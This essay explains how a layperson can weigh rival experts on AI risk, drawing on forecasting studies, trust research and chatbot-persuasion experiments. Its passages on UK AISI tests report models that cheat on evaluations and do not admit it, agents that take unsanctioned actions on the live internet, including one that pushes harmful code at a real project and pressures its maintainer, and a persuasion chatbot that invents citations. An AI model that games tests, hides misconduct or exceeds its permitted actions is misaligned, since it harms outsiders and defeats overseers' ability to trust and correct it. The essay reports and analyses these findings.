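Three of the worried side's predictions are older than ChatGPT. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote five years before he co-founded Anthropic, warned that systems would find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing mess and so closes its eyes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI might behave well while weak and stop once strong. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to break into other machines.

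Sceptics made predictions too. Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that making neural networks bigger was already running into limits. LeCun said in Toronto in 2023 that engineers would keep AI under control as they improved it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on society would take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

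To find out what the other side expected, the pharmacist can use a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the probabilities that 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics gave for 37 events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030 or earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a good source on what has happened since.

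| Prediction | Who made it | What people had seen by late 2026 | Did the other side expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models will game their tests | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Every model that AISI checked for this tried to cheat | Partly, since sceptics can treat it as an ordinary engineering fault |
| Models will deceive people when it pays | Bostrom, 2014 | Models didn't reliably admit cheating when asked | Seldom. The median sceptic in 2023 gave 5% to sustained deception of experts by 2030, and the median worried participant 15% |
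| Models will resist limits | Omohundro, 2008 | Agents broke rules to finish tasks, but a test for sabotage found none | No. Sceptics gave 1%, and worried participants 25%, to testers finding by 2030 that a model could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Current methods will stall | Marcus, 2022 | Progress continued, and in some areas sped up | No |
| Systems will stay controllable tools | LeCun, 2023 | People still run the systems, but agents have acted against strangers | Yes, for systems as weak as today's |
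| Effects will arrive slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Too early to tell | No, if AI comes to outdo people at most work |

### What the testers found

The prediction about gaming tests has done best. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked. Nobody had prompted them to cheat, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of test runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

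AISI added that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive, and that it found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. This leaves open whether the problem will grow as systems improve, which is the question that matters most for catastrophic risk.

The models' failure to admit cheating is the closest result in these tests to the deception Bostrom described, but it could have a more ordinary cause. Suppose a company penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut. The model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. A worried reader would say that it had learned to hide misconduct to avoid the penalty. A sceptic could answer that the training had only reduced talk of shortcuts, which is very different from producing an AI with secret plans.

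AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine hacking test of AI agents. The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations, across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. AISI knows of no resulting harm, and couldn't tell how far the model realised that its targets were real.

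This looks a lot like Omohundro's robot, but the motive seems different. Omohundro expected machines to break in to protect themselves and gather resources, while Mythos 5 was trying to finish an assignment. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It admitted that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". That professional testers were surprised is some evidence that the result wasn't obvious beforehand.

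AISI published a follow-up on 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Mitchell argued in Toronto that a machine able to understand people would know what they didn't want. The attack counts against her argument if the model knew its targets were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it may have misread its situation, a mistake a smarter machine might not make. More reassuringly, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

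### How the sceptics' predictions fared

The claim that current methods will stall has done worst. According to AISI, the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour in late 2023, and over 40% by 2025. In spring 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

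The 2023 forecasts suggest that the proof counts in favour of the sceptics, though a layperson might see it as a victory for the people who fear AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups whether an AI system would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%, so the proof favours the sceptics by two to one if it meets the question's conditions, as it seems to. Neither group thought such a result would change the risk of catastrophe much. The worried participants would have put that risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics would have stayed near 0.1%.

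Someone can therefore doubt that AI will cause extinction and still expect it to keep advancing. The median sceptic in the project gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. So Marcus's failed prediction should lower the pharmacist's trust in forecasts that progress will hit a wall, but it is weak evidence about sceptics who never made such a forecast.

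The prediction that AI's effects will be slow is harder to judge. Investors have moved quickly, judging by Anthropic's market value, but Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about changes in work and institutions, which they expected to take decades. Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't contradict them, since they expected AI's capabilities to advance faster than people put them to use.

### How far one result should move her

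Suppose the pharmacist is comparing two accounts. The worried account is that capable systems will break rules, and conceal it, when that helps them finish a task. The rival account is that such behaviour is rare and engineers soon remove it. She starts with a 25% probability that the worried account is right. She thinks the year's test results were 80% likely if the worried account is right and 30% likely if the rival account is.

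The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 30, or about 2.7. Her odds go from 1:3 to about 2.7:3, so her confidence in the worried account rises from 25% to about 47%.

Her estimate of catastrophe rises by much less. Even if the worried account is right about today's systems, catastrophe also requires that AI become far more powerful, that the fault survive all attempts to fix it, and that people fail to stop the result. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the worried account is right and 1% if the rival account is. Her overall estimate then rises from 5.75% before the results to about 10% after them. The 20% doesn't change, because the results concern an early step in the argument.

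The answer depends heavily on what the rival account predicted, as the table shows.

| What she observes | Her confidence in the worried account, from 25% | Her estimate of catastrophe, from 5.75% |
|---|---|---|
| The results, which the rival account made 30% likely | 47% | 10% |
| The same results, if the rival account made them 70% likely | 28% | 6.2% |
| No such results, when the rival account made them 30% likely | 9% | 2.7% |

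If sceptics expected cheating all along, she has learned almost nothing from it. The last row shows that the result could also have counted against the worried account, because well-behaved models would have cut her estimate by about half.

Her 25% was a guess. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not chance, and that a single probability can hide this. In its example, you have seen three faces of a die, one of which has a star, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. The pharmacist can likewise start with a range. If she begins anywhere between 10% and 40%, the same results raise her estimate to between 23% and 64%, depending on where she started.

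### The search for questions that would settle it

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried group was recruited largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The Forecasting Research Institute says the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

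At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than the AI risks laypeople usually need to consider. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The arguments accounted for little of even this small shift. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had begun giving AI that spring.

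Each side could set out the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The project therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a side's mind. Participants and organisers suggested about 250. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

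Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how the best question their project found would affect a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers find the abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap widens. If testers don't find them, Yael drops to 19.4%. The expected gap across the two outcomes is about 21.5 points, so the question would close about 5% of the disagreement.

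That is discouraging, but it follows partly from the arithmetic. By the rule behind Carlsmith's test, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%, so almost any question will look unimportant to him in advance. The same crux could be more useful to an undecided layperson. Suppose she gives the worried group's view a 25% chance of being right and uses the two groups' forecasts of 25% and 1%. A positive finding would raise her 25% to about 89%, and no finding by the end of 2030 would lower it to 20%. She shouldn't count July's events in AISI's laboratory as a positive finding, because they fell well short of the abilities in question.

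She should treat those forecasts as tentative. Participants gave most questions about ten minutes each, and the worried group put this one at 40% in the quick round and 25% after about an hour's thought.

The two groups also wanted different evidence, and each would be moved most by its own side changing its mind. For worried participants, that meant prominent safety researchers halving their own estimates, which would not move the median sceptic at all. For sceptics, it meant superforecasters becoming alarmed. Sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. By that standard, the events of 2026 should have affected them more than anything they read in 2023, and it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

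The groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population. The median sceptic put the chance at 30% and the median worried participant at 40%. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which a layperson can follow more easily than the theory of machine goals.

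According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the study was later published in *Risk Analysis*, in 2025, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Most of its questions are due to be settled in 2030. The institute says it is an open question how far whoever does best on those should then be trusted about 2100.

### Predictions that nothing could contradict

Some predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. "Systems will stay controllable" has no date and names no event that would refute it, and "AI will resist limits" is just as vague until someone specifies which limits. The 2023 participants ran into this problem even with carefully written questions. One sceptic objected that models might pass the METR test in a "Yes, but only barely" way that endangered nobody. A worried participant called one of his own forecasts "essentially meaningless" because the outcome depended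 entirely on who was judging.

Other apparent predictions are explanations given after the event. LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in may be correct, but he and Hinton both gave their explanations after the break-in was known. In Seoul, LeCun exempted mathematics and software from his claim that present AI only reproduces existing knowledge. AI's results had been most striking in those two fields, so a layperson would want to know whether he was already making the exception in 2023.

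Even if a recorded prediction comes true, people on the same side may disagree about what it means for AI risk. The project asked participants to imagine two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. After about an hour it was 17%, lower than before they considered the disasters, perhaps because an early disaster might frighten governments into acting. One member of the group said 90% and another said 6%.

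The hardest claims to check are those that no test could settle before a catastrophe. If Bostrom is right, a dangerous system would behave well in tests until it was strong enough not to need to. Both sides therefore predict good behaviour, so the fact that Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage doesn't help a layperson choose between his view and LeCun's. Bad behaviour is more informative. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did, which isn't what anyone would expect if engineers were removing such faults as they went.

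A claim that can't be checked may still be true, but the success of checkable claims doesn't count in its favour. Sometimes a related claim can be tested instead. Nobody can test whether a superhuman AI would bide its time, but testers can find out whether present models behave worse when nothing suggests they are being watched, and the two sides could write down what they expect before the results come in. Sceptics also make claims that can't be checked. Some LEAP forecasters expect small disasters to lead to protective rules in time. A small disaster would show how governments respond to small disasters, but they might have far less time to respond to a system already beyond their control.

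## How people in fact choose which AI experts to believe

Few people would grade old forecasts or compare each camp's predictions with the testers' results, as the pharmacist did. Most will hear Hinton or LeCun for a few minutes and form an impression. Psychologists have studied how people form such impressions, but mostly of experts on subjects like climate change and medicine, where scientists agree more than they do about AI.

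### What people look for in an expert

*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) presents a questionnaire for measuring how much readers trust an expert they encounter online. In the first study, 237 people, mostly young women, read an invented blog post by a researcher who had tested a drug meant to sharpen thinking. They then rated him on 18 pairs of opposite words, such as "honest" and "dishonest".

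People's answers about an expert fell into three groups: competence, integrity (being honest and fair) and benevolence (meaning well towards others). A second sample of 345 people showed the same pattern. In a third study, of 137 people, changing what readers learned about the expert altered their ratings of all three qualities.

Readers' ratings of the three qualities were related. Those who rated the researcher higher on benevolence also tended to rate him higher on integrity, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation between benevolence and competence was weaker, at 0.37. Because the questionnaire supplied the words, the ratings show which judgements go together but not what readers would have noticed without prompting.

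People also seem to reward self-criticism. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, participants read about a researcher and rated him on a version of the same questionnaire. They trusted him more when he criticised himself and said he intended to reform. This is encouraging for Anderson, who wants laypeople to favour scientists who respond to criticism, though admitting a fault in one study is easier than admitting that one was wrong about extinction.

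Whether advice matches people's expectations can affect its credibility as much as who gives it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to either a nurse or an AI system. Some of the advice was what people would expect, such as going to hospital with chest discomfort. The rest was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux when other facts made a heart attack unlikely. People found the surprising advice less credible, and this gap was about as large as the one between the nurse and the AI, sometimes larger. The gap between expected and surprising advice was also wider for chest pain than for a question about diet, so people may rely on common sense most when the stakes are high.

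### Experts who share one's values

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and two colleagues asked why the public stays divided on questions that scientists largely agree about. People were much more likely to see a scientist with elite credentials as an expert if his position matched their cultural values, UPI (2010) reported. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* lists the subjects as climate change, nuclear waste and laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns. Kahan's group concluded that values also shape people's beliefs about what most scientists think.

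If Kahan is right, telling people about a scientific consensus should push them further apart, because each side will believe only the scientists it likes. The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2017) replies in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that this mostly hasn't happened. He was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism, but a later experiment by other researchers supports him.

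In *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues asked each of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people cause climate change, and to rate their own belief from 0 to 100 at each level. In the 847-person control group, belief rose by 0.24 points for each additional percentage point of agreement, or about 11 points between 50% and 97%. Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs started far apart but changed in much the same way. The two findings are compatible, since people can disagree about which scientists are experts and still respond similarly to a given level of agreement.

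### What people make of agreement and dispute

Orchinik and colleagues also found that people rated scientists as both more skilled and more biased when the scientists agreed more. People apparently reasoned that a field might agree because its members had found the truth or because they were all biased in the same direction. Goldman's worry about the guru's followers is similar. Inferences about skill and bias accounted for 45% of the effect of agreement on belief in the main study, but only 9% in one of two further samples, so their importance is uncertain.

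When expert agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of people lowered their belief in climate change. Some may have been suspicious of near-unanimity, but careless answers could explain much of the result, because two extra points of agreement would raise belief by only about half a point on average.

If people judge AI researchers in the same way, they will rate an evenly split field as about 7 points less skilled and about 5 points less biased than one with 97% agreement. Hinton and LeCun would both seem somewhat less skilled because they disagree, which is partly fair. Nobody has tested whether this happens with AI.

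Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, gave 605 Americans a real dispute about dark matter, marijuana or rising sea levels and asked how often each of 30 possible causes leads scientists to disagree. Based on the answers, the causes fell into three groups: methods and competence, interests and values, and the difficulty of the subject. People thought all three were fairly common. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always), every group averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 on every topic.

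Conservatives blamed interests and values for scientists' disagreement about sea levels more than liberals did. In a second study, 373 people read about dietary salt or nanotechnology. Conservatives and believers in conspiracy theories thought science less credible, and people who thought so tended to blame interests and values. People's attitudes generally predicted their explanations better than their knowledge did. Dieckmann and Johnson also describe a German experiment in which people suspected selfish motives more when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university.

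A layperson who learns that LeCun runs a start-up and Bengio is a professor may put their dispute about AI risk down to money, although LeCun's confidence is older than his company. The difficulty of the subject is a better explanation, since nobody has seen the kind of system they disagree about.

### Experiments on AI messengers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had 2,142 Americans read that AI helps the environment, read that it harms it, or read nothing. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

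| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures show the change compared with people who read nothing. Participants' views depended heavily on the message and hardly at all on who delivered it. But the journalist was passing on scientists' findings, so participants had little reason to trust one version more than the other. The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore the difference between an independent scientist and a company's chief executive. The negative text also made people about 10 points gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, although it was about energy use.

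Labels can affect trust when the contrast between them is sharper. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which tested how people judge fallacies, participants trusted arguments labeled as human-written more than those labeled as AI-written.

Other recent experiments varied the message and kept the speaker the same. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. These results show campaigners which themes move people, but not which danger is greatest. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks and compared packets that described AI in human terms with packets that did not.

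*Paper Summary* lists what Americans and Dutch people saw in an earlier study, including a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking, and articles from Vox and Salon. Awareness of the risk rose after all of them, but the content changed with the speaker, so the results can't show whether people were responding to Musk or to what he said.

**No published experiment has shown laypeople two rival experts on AI risk and recorded whom they believed.** The AI Impacts polls varied the arguments, and the Harvard audience heard only Soares. Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could invent two experts, have one warn of extinction and the other dismiss the risk, and randomly swap their prizes, employers and forecasting records. If people chose the same position whichever expert held it, they would be judging the conclusion rather than the expert.

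People may learn about AI risk from video creators rather than scientists or journalists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI pays creators to discuss the subject. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Viewers who trust a sponsored creator are relying on that creator's choice of experts, which the sponsor has influenced.

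### Whom Americans trust about AI

Americans doubt the good faith of AI scientists more than their ability. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports national surveys that used a five-point scale. In 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, close to the 3.91 for scientists in general. They scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general, and 2.67 for sharing the respondent's values, against 3.19. Respondents rated AI scientists as a group, so the results don't show whether people would trust Hinton more than LeCun.

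People seem to trust AI experts more when they are independent. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a late-May Morning Consult poll in which 54% of adults trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. The network released the poll for a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had no obvious reason to want that result.

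The same poll asked whose judgement on regulating AI people would trust more. Their member of Congress got 34% and an AI company's chief executive 26%, while 40% weren't sure. Among people who use AI several times a day, the chief executive led by 44% to 34%. Heavy users may have learned something from the products, or they may like the companies. Knowing how to use a chatbot gives them little insight into whether its makers can control a much stronger system.

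Party matters much less for AI than for climate change. Walter and colleagues combined 13 questions about scientists into one score. Liberals and conservatives differed by 1.32 points on climate scientists in 2023, but by only 0.28 on AI scientists in 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found that 47% of Republicans, 49% of Democrats and 50% of independents thought AI mostly or very risky for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a slightly wider gap in February and March, when 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans held a negative view of AI.

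Concern was widespread before the resignations and warnings of the autumn. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more Americans were concerned about AI than excited by it. Our World in Data reports that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast.

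These figures don't show that most Americans side with Hinton, since someone who shares the median researcher's estimate of 5% could also reasonably be very concerned. The polls on trust are also all American, and people in countries with other institutions may trust different messengers.

### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and why. The group sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and some answers fit more than one.

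| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Could the person still think AI risk serious? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Yes |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Yes, if they fear permanent loss of control |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Yes, if they expect one later |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | No |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Yes |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | Only if they expect AI to change |
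| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Probably not |

Many of these people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and some said AI worried them in other ways. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%), and climate change came up often. The sample was not representative. In an earlier, weighted survey by the same group, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

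The reported themes are all about AI, and none concerns whether signatories such as Hinton deserved trust. This doesn't prove that the signatures had no effect, because the question asked respondents for their view of a sentence. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons. Still, the absence of such themes fits the finding by Brodeur and colleagues that content influences people more than its source does.

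Some answers depended on claims that a layperson can check. One person argued that companies clearly control what AI does because they filter out illegal and sexual material. Others said that AI can only do what people program it to do. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". The unsanctioned attacks in AISI's tests are evidence against this belief, regardless of which laureate is right about extinction.

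### Which habits mislead

Some of these habits are close to what philosophers recommend, and others could lead a layperson badly astray.

| What people do | What a philosopher would advise | Effect on a choice between AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Credit experts whose conclusions suit their values | Goldman: look for evidence that doesn't depend on the conclusion | Misleads |
| Doubt claims that sound wrong | Grundmann: true theories often sound absurd | Misleads |
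| Favour experts who seem to mean well | Anderson: check whether they answer their critics | Misleads if both experts are sincere |
| Treat interests and values as one kind of bias | Goldman: find out what each expert stands to gain | Mostly harmless |
| Read agreement as a sign of skill or of shared bias | Goldman: ask how independent the experts are | Mostly harmless |
| Say they aren't sure | Huemer: suspend judgement when experts disagree | Harmless, unless they take it to mean there is no danger |

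Crediting experts who agree with you can be reasonable. Kitcher's scientists do it when they calibrate a colleague against their own opinions, but they know the field. The mistake is to count the agreement twice. Suppose the pharmacist is 70% confident that AI is dangerous and picks Hinton as the better expert only because he agrees with her. If she then treats his warning as new evidence from someone who is right 70% of the time, her confidence rises to 84%, although she has learned nothing. A reader who began 70% confident that AI is safe and picked LeCun in the same way would become 84% confident that it is safe.

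People who judge claims by how plausible they sound could doubt either side. The idea of machines wiping out humanity sounds like a film, while the idea that something much cleverer than people will stay obedient may sound naive. An expert's apparent kindness is also a poor guide. A warning can seem more caring than a reassurance, but kind experts are no more likely to be right about how machines behave.

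People may also neglect the best evidence, which is whether an expert has been right before. None of the word pairs that Hendriks and colleagues used covers this, though Mercier thinks people do consider it in ordinary life. They seldom can with AI experts, because interviews rarely mention an expert's earlier forecasts.

The pharmacist can check for the first habit by imagining that Hinton and LeCun had swapped conclusions. If she would then find LeCun's work more impressive and Hinton's motives more suspect, she has been judging the experts by their conclusions.

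## Whether to ask a chatbot to settle the dispute

The pharmacist could also skip the interviews and ask a chatbot whether Hinton or LeCun is right. Chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, including both sides of this dispute. She can't question either man, but she can ask a chatbot as many follow-up questions as she likes. If, like many of the experts in Field's survey, she has never heard of instrumental convergence, she can ask for an explanation in terms of drugs and patients. Lackey wants advisers who give reasons and answer questions, and a chatbot does both.

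### The forecasting record

AI systems also have a long record of scored forecasts, which neither laureate has. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments between AI bots and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, far too small to distinguish from a tie. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July, mentions that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. AFP later reported that bots had taken the top two places.

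Good Judgment doubts that AI models have caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relied on the institute's own scoreboard. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that its client work had shown no such parity, though it called its sample small, and that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". The margin was large in 2025 but not in 2026.

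Good Judgment's better objection is that the questions are all short-term. Metaculus's spring tournament scored 297 questions, all about events due by May 2026. That is a far longer record than Kokotajlo's or LeCun's, but it is no more useful for judging predictions about 2100 than the superforecasters' records are.

Alexander ran into this limit himself. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he remained hopeful, arguing that the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He admitted that this was "a bad look", because he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters. His reason may well be sound, but if the pharmacist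 accepts it, she should also apply it to forecasts she likes.

### What chatbots answer about AI risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the main extinction question from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
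| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Someone who asked ten chatbots would therefore find a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers. Kauk doubts that the models reached it independently. They probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls, forecasters or the like. If they are repeating the surveys, they would answer about 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 50%, and their agreement is no better evidence than that of the guru's followers. By the formula for shared errors, 241 answers whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would be about as informative as two independent ones.

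So if the pharmacist has taken 5% from the surveys as her starting point, she shouldn't raise it in response to the chatbots' 10%, because that would count the researchers' views twice.

Adding more bots can even make a group perform worse. In the summer tournament that Wilson describes, the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by about 12 points per question.

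Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model costing $0.03 per million tokens (the small units of text that companies charge for) answered 7.0%, and one costing $16 answered 13.2%. More capable models may judge the risk better, and Kauk cites early evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves, such as which questions they will answer correctly. But models can also differ in their training, and newer models, which are usually better, did not give higher estimates than older ones. Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether its answer stays the same. Until somebody does this, the link with price is not a good reason to trust the higher estimates.

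Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, and failures of the organisations that build AI in only 1%. Most published warnings are also about loss of control, so this pattern may not be due to the influence of the models' developers.

A single answer is also noisy. Kauk asked every model five times at each setting, and nearly half of the variation among single answers came from asking the same model the same question again. Kauk used only one English wording, in a fresh conversation with no web access, so the results don't show how much rewording would change the answers. Rewording can have a huge effect on people's answers, as the college graduates' estimates showed.

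### Arguing for either side

Campaigners worried about AI have already built a chatbot to persuade people. They gave it arguments that AI would kill everyone and invited people to bring it their objections. They judged about a third of its replies to be basically perfect. When one critic asked it about expert opinion, it cited a paper for a 69% figure and a quotation that weren't in the paper, and gave links that didn't work. The creators replied that the chatbot had also said, in the same conversation, that surveys don't show a majority of researchers expecting doom. They added that their page warns about invented links.

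Another reader asked whether the same method would work for a false belief, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The creators said their method worked because the arguments were valid. They also said they kept the bot's instructions private because somebody might rewrite them to argue for anything.

Chatbots can strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. Costello had reported in 2024 that talking with a chatbot made people believe less in conspiracy theories, which many took as a hopeful sign. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either for it or against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when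 it argued against. Nine in ten of the theories were false. The chatbot in this first test had its safeguards removed, but the ordinary version was about as persuasive in both directions.

The participants were undecided, like the pharmacist, and on average the chatbot persuaded them no better when it argued for the truth. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, while arguing for one raised it by only 4.6. Under that instruction, the chatbot sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

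That is encouraging, but 4.6 points is not zero. A chatbot can mislead by choosing which true statements to include, and a reader who checks each one will find nothing wrong. Accuracy also helped because there was good evidence against most of the theories. Nobody has evidence that strong against Hinton's or LeCun's view on extinction, so a chatbot could argue accurately for either view.

How persuasive an AI is seems to depend more on how much material it presents than on the quality of that material. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved listeners' agreement by 8.3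 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. This undermines Goldman's hope that debate will reveal the better-informed side, because a chatbot can produce a reply to anything.

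Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade you doesn't seem to help much. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with conspiracy beliefs. When researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by about 9 points, with no detectable loss of effect. Asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies without making them detectably less persuasive. But the short conversations still contained nearly 18 claims each, compared with about 12 in Hackenburg's slowed-down version, so brevity may help only if it leaves few claims.

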